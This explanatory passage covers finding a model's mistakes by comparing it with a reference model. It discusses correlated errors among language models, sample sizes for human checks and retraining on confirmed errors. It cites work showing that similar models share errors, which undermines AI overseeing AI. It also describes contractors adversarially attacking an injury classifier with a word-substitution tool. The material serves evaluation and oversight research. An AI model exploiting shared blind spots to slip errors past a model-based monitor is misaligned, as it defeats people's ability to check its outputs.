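Two models that learn from the same data can learn the same mistake. If the training photographs include many starfish on sand and no gloves, both models may treat any five-pointed shape on sand as a starfish. They are likely to share even more mistakes if the target was trained on the reference's answers, since it learned the wrong answers as if they were correct. Similar designs can also lead to shared mistakes. Two networks that shrink every photograph to the same small size will both lose the stitching that shows the object is a glove.

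Language models can also share a convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six science questions on which four models gave the same wrong answer. In one, all four calculated an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole, while the answer key had 11.44 kJ per gram, the same quantity in other units. Whether that is a real mistake depends on which units the question required. In another, all four set up a problem about rotation the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536, a match that random arithmetic slips would be very unlikely to produce.

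*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often models make the same errors and how much a common origin matters. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. These and the other recorded features explained only a third of the variation between pairs. On another leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

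Later studies disagree about whether models from the same family share more errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 small models estimating unknown quantities and finds no clear difference in shared error between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Choosing a reference from a different company is therefore a sensible start, but the engineer still has to measure how many errors it shares with the target.

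A reference can also lose its independence. Andreassen and colleagues studied unusual image models that became more like standard classifiers after full training on ImageNet. Fine-tuning a reference on the target's training data may make the reference more accurate but hide more of the target's errors.

### Does the overlap grow as models improve?

Coverage depends on the fraction of their mistakes that models share. Several studies find that this fraction rises with accuracy, even though more accurate models make fewer mistakes overall.

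Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure overlap on multiple-choice questions with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. c_exp is the same probability for two independent models that give the correct option the same average probabilities as these two and divide the rest evenly among the wrong options. Suppose each question has four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.8. Then c_exp = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 0.653. If c_obs is 0.75, CAPA is 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as the independent ones would.

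Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with the models in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate models had higher average CAPA on both tests, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern after controlling for company and architecture.

However, CAPA treats all wrong options as equally attractive, while a real question may have one tempting wrong option and two absurd ones. Two otherwise unrelated models could both choose the tempting one. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore use the other 36 of their 38 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide, and count only the agreement beyond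 that. On average, pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than this baseline. A search for disagreements misses a shared error whatever its cause, but the cause matters when choosing a reference, because switching to another model is unlikely to help if nearly every model chooses the same wrong option.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) provide the most direct evidence about recent models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had language models judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. The table gives the results for 400 comparisons from RewardBench. The last column is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over pairs of judges, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the judges err on exactly the same comparisons.

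| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters | 66% | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |

The three models in the last row come from different companies, yet their errors overlap the most. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and those of an open-weight one was only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause.

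Faulty labels could account for part of the correlation between the judges' errors. With 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56, two judges are both marked wrong on about 4.8% of comparisons, when independent errors would give 0.6%. If 3% of the labels were wrong and both judges were right on those comparisons, label mistakes would account for most of the 4.8%. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed, but they did this for the open-weight judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels have little effect.

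### An accurate reference or an independent one?

Coverage depends only on how many of the target's errors the reference repeats. The reference's own accuracy affects how many false alarms people must sort through. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a reference that raises few false alarms and one that repeats fewer of the target's errors.

Suppose the target gets 10,000 of 100,000 inputs wrong on a two-class task. One candidate reference is a larger model from the same family. The other comes from a different developer, learned from different data and is less accurate. With invented but plausible overlaps, the yield and coverage formulas give these results:

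| | Similar reference | Different reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's errors | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Errors shared with the target | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Disagreements | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| Disagreements where the target is wrong | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Yield | 86% | 57% |
| Coverage | 60% | 80% |

The better reference depends on how many disagreements people can check. If they can check only 3,000, a random selection will contain about 2,570 target errors with the similar reference and 1,710 with the different one. If they can check all the disagreements, they will find 2,000 more errors with the different reference but need 7,000 more labels. These extra errors may be especially useful to find, because a mistake common to a whole family of models is likely to be systematic.

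The engineer can also use the two references in turn. After people have checked the 7,000 disagreements with the similar reference, she looks for inputs on which the similar reference agreed with the target but the different one disagreed. These include at least 2,000 of the 4,000 hidden errors, because the different reference shares only 2,000 errors with the target. They also include 5,000 to 6,000 of the different reference's own mistakes. The second round's yield is between 25% and 44%, and the two rounds together find at least 80% of the target's errors.

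All of this requires an estimate of the overlap between the target's errors and each candidate reference's. A labelled test set of 1,000 inputs would contain about 100 of this target's errors, and the engineer can count how many of them each candidate repeats. If the similar reference repeats 40, the 95% confidence interval for its share is about 30% to 50%, which is narrow enough to distinguish it from a candidate that repeats 20.

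Someone without labels can get a rough indication of whether two models make the same mistakes by comparing how they write. Tieman and Markou collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space they saved by compressing two models' responses together instead of separately. A large saving means the texts have many patterns in common. After they corrected for character frequency, the least similar fifth of pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar fifth (0.086 against 0.167). But with other differences held constant, the average rank correlation was only −0.22, so this measure is a poor guide to any single pair.

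A reference that is similar to one of the targets can also distort comparisons between them. Goel and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B grade other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

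### Where a better reference can come from

The reference usually comes from a larger model. *Large Disagreement Modelling* (2023), a blog post, gives a small example. It compares how two models marked dates and the names of people and organisations in *Guardian* news articles. One was a small model from spaCy, a language-processing library, and the other was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. A person then reviewed the differences in an annotation tool.

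In one published example, the small model had trouble with company names and the large one with dates. In another, where every word began with a capital letter, both were wrong. The large model had been given only the category names, and the author thinks a fuller explanation or a few examples would probably have helped. Reviewing disagreements can therefore also suggest ways to improve the reference. The post shows that the procedure takes little effort to set up, but it doesn't give a yield, so it doesn't show how well the procedure works. Its author also worked for the company that sells the annotation tool.

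Another option is to give the same model more time. The simplest way is to ask it the same question repeatedly and take the most common answer. This corrects occasional errors, but it can make an error more likely when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the most common of 15 answers will be right only 21% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds that, for the open-weight models tested, a stable preference for a wrong answer accounts for essentially all the agreement on wrong answers.

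A reference can find more errors when it is asked a different question. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes medical scenarios in which GPT-4o mini, told to concentrate on one task, never mentioned a second critical finding in the same material. A separate model then checked for omissions and found them all. Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem in the one reasoning model tested. The second pass probably helped because its instructions were broader, and an engineer could give a reference broader instructions without changing the model.

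An ensemble, which combines several models' answers, works only if its members make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote could still be a useful reference for a weak target, but the best single model would be more accurate and would mean running one model instead of 15.

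A reference can be more accurate because it has more information, even if it isn't a more capable model. Suppose a car's on-board camera model misclassifies a plastic bag as a rock. The manufacturer could later process the recording with a model whose input also includes the next five seconds, when the bag blows away. Test cars might also carry a laser scanner that customers' cars lack, and darkness or glare would not affect the scanner in the same way as a camera. Such a reference can use the same network design as the target and still share fewer of its errors, because some of the target's mistakes come from missing information. The two would still share mistakes caused by faulty training labels.

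### When no better model exists

The developer of the most accurate model available has no better model to compare it with, and the model can't simply report what it is missing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a short proof. If two inputs look identical to a system, it will report the same thing about both, so examining them one at a time can't reveal that they differ. The system can learn of the difference only from a source that tells the two inputs apart, and the proof doesn't require that source to be more accurate overall.

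A weaker model can therefore serve as the reference, but with a drawback. The averages that Hossain and colleagues report allow a rough calculation for a frontier judge that is 92% accurate, and so makes 80 errors per 1,000 comparisons.

| Reference | Disagreements per 1,000 | Target errors among them | Yield | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier judge (92% accurate, correlation 0.56) | 65 | 32 | 50% | 40% |
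| Open-weight judge (66% accurate, correlation 0.07) | 348 | 44 | 13% | 55% |

The open-weight judge reveals 12 more errors, but people have to examine 283 more disagreements to find them. A low error correlation alone doesn't make a judge a good reference. The open-weight judge's errors are nearly independent of the frontier judge's, but it still hides 45% of the frontier judge's errors, because a judge that is wrong a third of the time will often be wrong on the same comparison by chance.

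Several weaker models together can reveal more of a model's errors than one of them alone. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, so at least 83% of the questions it missed were answered correctly by some other model. An engineer who examined every question on which any model's answer differed from the best model's would find all of those errors, but would also have to read many mistakes by the weaker models.

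Adding models to the comparison eventually stops helping. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together, so an engineer has to count such failures directly. Comparison can still reveal some of these errors, because models that are all wrong can choose different wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 multiple-choice questions that 37 models all got wrong. Depending on the question, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about a quarter, roughly what random guessing would give, to all 37.

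Tools can supply evidence that no model has, for example by running the code a model wrote or searching for documents about its answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tests document search on medical questions for which all eight candidate answers agreed. On three benchmarks, between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. After reading retrieved evidence against the answer, the model changed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the correct ones. Telling the model to argue the other side without giving it evidence changed none, so the changes depended on the evidence.

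If 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong (13.4%, as on the benchmark with the fewest such errors), these rates would produce 48 to 84 changed answers, including 19 to 36 that had been wrong. People who checked only the changed answers would find errors more often than in a random sample of unanimous answers, but they would miss at least 98 of the 134 errors.

Later events can settle some questions without people or tools. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But once the outcome is known, a developer can score every forecast, including those on which the models agreed. A lender can similarly check its predictions against whether borrowers repaid, although it never learns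 whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### How many agreements should people check?

For most tasks, the only way to measure the hidden errors is to draw a random sample of the inputs on which the models agree and have people label it. Another language model can't replace the people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The models agreed more with each other (a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78) than with the human consensus (0.52 to 0.60). Free labelling suits this check best, because the models all give the same answer, and asking people whether it is correct would suggest it to them.

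The necessary sample size depends on how rare the hidden errors are. If people check n agreements and find no errors, the highest error rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Finding no errors among 300 agreements shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%. In the million-input pool where the models shared half the reference's errors, 500 of the 990,000 agreements were wrong. A sample of 300 would have an 86% chance of containing no errors, and the engineer could then conclude only that there were probably fewer than about 9,800 hidden errors. People would have to check about 5,900 agreements to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

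The check is much cheaper for less accurate models. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin w, the engineer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

For a rate near 2% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 750.

Suppose the beach-photograph company's two models disagree on 20,000 of its 500,000 photographs, and adjudicating a random sample of these disagreements suggests that the target is wrong on 14,000 of them. People then label 600 of the 480,000 agreements and find 12 errors, or 2%. That implies about 9,600 hidden errors, so the search covers about 59% of the target's errors, and the target's overall error rate is about 4.7%. Because the sample contains only 12 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the number of hidden errors is wide, from about 5,000 to 16,700, which corresponds to coverage between 74% and 46%.

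A third model can help people find more errors per label. Suppose it disagrees with the first two models on 24,000 of the 480,000 cases where they agree. People could label 300 of those cases and 300 of the other 456,000. Finding 60 errors in the first sample and 3 in the second would imply 4,800 hidden errors in the smaller group and 4,560 in the larger one. The first sample would also give the engineer 60 mistakes to study, five times as many as the simple random sample did. She still needs the second sample because only it can contain errors that all three models share.

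## Does training on the mistakes repair the model?

Once people have confirmed a few hundred of the target's mistakes, an engineer can add them to the training data with the correct labels and train the target further. This usually reduces the kinds of mistakes the search found. It is less clear whether this works better than training it on the same number of randomly chosen inputs with correct labels, because many experiments leave out that comparison.

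### The loop and its three measurements

In each round of the loop, the engineer runs a disagreement search, has people label the results, trains the target on them along with its old data, and searches again with the retrained target.

To check whether a round worked, she measures errors on the cases she trained on, on fresh cases of the same kind, and on ordinary data. Suppose the beach-photograph company trains one copy of its target on 2,000 labelled disagreements and another on 2,000 random photographs. The numbers in the table are invented.

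| Error rate on | Before | After random photographs | After disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that the search found | 100% | 70% | 3% |
| Fresh photographs of gloves on sand | 30% | 27% | 9% |
| 10,000 ordinary photographs | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The fall to 3% shows only that the target has learned these particular photographs, possibly by memorising them. Even the copy trained on random photographs gets 30% of them right, because the search picked cases that one particular version of the target got wrong, and any further training changes some of its answers. The results on fresh photographs of gloves are better evidence of a repair.

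The repair barely changes overall accuracy. If gloves on sand make up 1% of ordinary photographs, cutting their error rate from 30% to 9% lowers the overall error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. That is less than the margin of error of each overall rate, which is about 0.4 points with 10,000 test photographs. Ordinary photographs are useful mainly for checking whether the training made the model much worse at other images.

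### Nine references that see the original

Wang and Ma (2020), in *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, ran the whole loop with human labels. Their target was a small network that predicts how people would rate the quality of a distorted picture. It takes only that picture as input, while the nine reference models also use the undistorted original. The researchers made a pool of 100,000 pictures by adding blur, noise, compression and other distortions to 10,000 photographs.

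The researchers compared the target with each reference. As in Wang and Simoncelli's competition, they selected pairs of pictures that one model scored as about equally good and the other scored very differently. Fifteen people rated every selected picture from 0 to 100. The researchers did this three times, training the target on the first two batches and keeping the third for testing. They tested each version of the target on pictures it had not yet trained on.

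Before the extra training, the target's scores had a rank correlation of 0.633 with people's ratings of the first batch. After training on that batch, the correlation on the second was 0.818. All nine references did worse on the second batch than on the first, so easier pictures probably don't explain the rise. Training on the second batch as well brought no further gain, with a correlation of 0.813 on the third. Eight of the nine references did better on the third batch than on the second, so the target's correlation should have risen too. Wang and Ma suspect that the target had begun to overfit the selected pictures, and took this as a sign to stop.

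The target had given high scores to severely darkened pictures. After the first round, its scores for two dark pictures that it hadn't trained on fell from 57 to 36 and from 69 to 52.

The target's average correlation on the test pictures from the four older databases rose from 0.860 to 0.871 over the two rounds. A copy that trained further on the old data alone reached 0.868, so the extra training explains most of that gain. The researchers also tested the target on two collections of photographs with real camera faults, which differ from the artificial distortions in the pool. Its correlation rose from 0.575 to 0.633 on one collection and from 0.403 to 0.533 on the other. The second round helped on both.

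Wang and Ma didn't train a copy on an equal number of pictures chosen at random from the pool and given human ratings. Such a sample would also have contained darkened pictures and might have corrected the same fault. As future work, they suggest comparing their search with other ways of choosing pictures under the same labelling budget.

### Digits and reward models

Pei and colleagues compared their method, DeepXplore, with random selection. They started with three small networks trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, added 100 images that DeepXplore had generated to make networks disagree to the training data, and trained for five more passes through the data. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points more than when they added 100 randomly selected images or 100 images from small-perturbation attacks.

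That is a large effect for 100 images, fewer than 0.2% of the training data. But it comes from one easy task, and the researchers call their evidence on fixing networks preliminary. They also labelled the generated images by a majority vote of the networks, so the experiment doesn't show what human labels would have added.

Luo and colleagues' January 2026 study of reward models is more recent but has a weaker comparison. They started with a model based on ArmoRM-Llama3-8B and trained it on 4,500 pairs of responses on which reward models had disagreed. A language model had chosen the better response in each pair. Luo and colleagues then tested the trained model on RewardBench 2.

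| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.534 | 0.545 |
| Focus | 0.642 | 0.588 |
| Mathematics | 0.516 | 0.561 |
| Following precise instructions | 0.366 | 0.381 |
| Safety | 0.780 | 0.764 |
| Ties | 0.570 | 0.641 |
| Overall, as reported | 0.568 | 0.599 |

The reported overall gain of 3.1 points doesn't match the category scores. The "before" figure is the plain average of the six scores above it, but averaging the six scores after training gives 0.580, a gain of only 1.2 points. Focus fell by 5.4 points and safety by 1.6, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the small size and narrow range of the training set.

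The experiment does not include a copy of the model trained on 4,500 randomly chosen pairs, so the gain may come from having more labels of any kind. It also does not test the retrained model on new disagreements. If the training pairs came evenly from all 45 pairings of the ten reward models, only a fifth of them involved ArmoRM, the starting model. ArmoRM may already have preferred the right response in many of the others.

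### When people do the searching

The most careful measurements come from an experiment that used no reference model. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to find a classifier's mistakes. The classifier reads a passage of fiction and a proposed next sentence, and should reject the sentence if it introduces an injury. A failure means accepting a sentence that introduces an injury.

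The contractors first wrote such failures by hand. The researchers then used the language model GPT-3 to paraphrase them, and finally gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. After each of these three stages, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary passage for each new one they added, so every classifier learned from 166,210 labelled passages and the gains can't come from having more labels.

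| Average time to find a failure | Original classifier | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Failures took about twice as long to find after training, with or without the tool. However, equal numbers of labels don't take equal work, since a contractor needs far longer to write a successful attack than to label a random passage. A disagreement search takes less human time because a computer does the searching.

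Performance stayed about the same on 100,033 new passages written without any attempt to fool the classifier. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries, and both wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. But 2 misses out of 2,447 are consistent with a true rate from 0.01% to 0.3%, so the miss rate on ordinary text could have halved or doubled without the test detecting it.

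Ziegler and colleagues also checked whether the training had created new faults. They ran the earlier classifiers on the passages that the final one had misclassified. The earlier classifiers got most of these wrong too, so the weaknesses were mostly old. An engineer can make the same check after a disagreement search by running the original target model on the retrained one's mistakes. If the original got most of them right, the retraining probably caused them.

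The contractors' attacks on the later classifiers tended to be borderline, such as a hint that somebody had died in the past. When the researchers attacked the classifiers, they used different tactics and found failures with direct injuries. The training had made the contractors' kind of attack harder without removing worse failures. Testing on new cases from the same search can miss those failures, so an engineer should also look for mistakes in some other way.

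Earlier findings on the side effects of such training for text models are mixed. Phang and colleagues cite two studies in which training on examples that people had written to fool a model improved results on other such examples but worsened them on text from different sources. They cite another in which collecting examples over many rounds improved performance.

### Too many gloves

Confirmed mistakes are a distorted sample, and a model trained on them can learn the distortion. Suppose the training data contain 1,900 photographs of starfish on sand and 100 of gloves on sand, and a certain blurred outline is three times as common among the gloves. The odds that a photograph with this outline shows a glove are 3 × 100 to 1,900, a probability of 14%, so "starfish" is the better answer.

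The engineer adds 900 confirmed mistakes to the training data. All of them are gloves, and the outline is as common among them as among the original 100. For a training photograph with that outline, the odds of a glove become 3 × 1,000 to 1,900, a probability of 61%, so a model that learns these proportions will output "glove". On the real beach, it will misclassify about 86% of the photographs with that outline.

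She could prevent this by giving the added gloves less weight in training, or by adding starfish photographs in their real proportion. Keeping the disagreements in which the reference was wrong would also help, because they include starfish that the target got right, and people have already labelled them. Wang and Ma took half of every training batch from the old databases, which limits the influence of the selected pictures.

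Training on a skewed set doesn't always do visible harm. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, 62% of the tool-assisted passages used for training contained injuries, compared with 10% of the original passages, but the final classifier didn't reject more harmless text. The added passages from all three stages made up only 11% of the training data, and the researchers already repeated the examples with injuries to balance the two classes.

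### Labels from people or from the reference?

The main alternative to human labelling is distillation. The engineer runs the reference on the whole pool and trains the target to reproduce the reference's output, often including the probabilities for every class. The target therefore also learns the reference's mistakes.

The engineer can combine human labels with the models' answers by accepting the answer wherever the two models agree and having people label only the disagreements. If the people make no mistakes, the only wrong labels left are the shared errors. The table compares the two approaches on one million inputs for a two-class task, using invented values for the overlaps.

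| | Much better reference | Slightly better reference |
|---|---|---|
| Target's errors | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Reference's errors | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Shared errors | 500 | 20,000 |
| Disagreements for people to label | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong labels with distillation | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong labels after people settle the disagreements | 500 | 20,000 |

With the much better reference, human labels add little to distillation. Distillation gives labels that are 99.9% correct without human work, and 10,000 human labels would correct only 500 more. With the slightly better reference, distillation improves little on the target's own answers, while human labels halve the number of wrong ones.

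If the target trained only on the disagreements, with the reference's answers as labels, 5% of the labels would be wrong in the first column and 40% in the second.

These counts don't directly predict the retrained model's error rate. A small target model may not be able to reproduce everything a large reference model does. It may also fail to learn scattered wrong labels, but it will probably learn those that follow a pattern, such as mittens labelled as socks.

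Wang and Ma's target trained first on 600,000 pairs of pictures that six models with access to the originals had compared, and then on human ratings. After the first stage, its correlation with human ratings was 0.910 and 0.870 on two of the older databases, but only 0.675 and 0.621 on the other two. Training on human ratings raised the lower figures to 0.822 and 0.861 and slightly reduced the higher ones. The human-rated pictures also included kinds of distortion that were missing from the first stage, so the improvement doesn't come only from better labels.

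Human labels also allow the target to become more accurate than its references. After one round of the loop, the target's correlation with human labels on the new batch was 0.818, compared with 0.730 for the best reference. If it had copied one reference, it would have done no better than that reference.

### Why later rounds find less

Even a successful repair makes the same reference less useful. For example, comparing the target with the much better reference in the table reveals 9,500 of the target's 10,000 errors. If retraining fixes 80% of those 9,500 and none of the 500 hidden ones, the target has 2,400 errors left. The next search can reveal 1,900 of them, so coverage falls from 95% to 79%.

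Skipping adjudication makes this worse because the target can also learn the reference's mistakes. If the target learns from the reference's answers and fixes the same number of errors, but also picks up half of the 500 mistakes that only the reference used to make, it gains 250 new errors.

| After retraining | Labels from people | Labels from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Target's errors | 2,400 | 2,650 |
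| Disagreements | 2,400 | 2,150 |
| Yield | 79% | 88% |
| Coverage | 79% | 72% |

The target that learned from the reference makes more mistakes, but it disagrees with the reference less often and its disagreements have a higher yield. An engineer who judged the repair by counting disagreements would therefore choose the worse model. To find out which model makes fewer mistakes, she needs human labels on a random sample of inputs, including ones on which the models agree.

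Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Troubleshooting Blind Image Quality Models in the Wild*, tried to solve the problem of a fixed reference by training the references too. Their ordinary camera photographs had no undistorted originals, so they couldn't use the nine references from the earlier experiment. Instead, they made 18 copies of the target, removed some of the weights or filters from each, and averaged random groups of eight copies to get 120 references. Earlier research had found that removing weights mostly harms a classifier's performance on difficult and unusual images. After people rated the selected photographs, the researchers trained both the target and its copies on them.

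The target's correlation with people was 0.570 on the first batch. After training on that batch, its correlation on the second was 0.553. The correlations of five other quality models that hadn't trained on the first batch fell by more, between 0.037 and 0.050. So the second batch was probably harder, and the target may have improved slightly.

Copies of the target are easy to make, but they probably share many of its errors, and training them all on the same new labels could make them even more alike. A separately developed model might reveal more of the target's errors. On the first batch of photographs, scores from HyperIQA, one of the five other models, had a correlation of 0.802 with people's scores, compared with 0.570 for the target. The search had chosen those photographs partly to expose the target's mistakes, which exaggerates the difference, but HyperIQA was also ahead on ordinary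 test photographs, by 0.902 to 0.862.
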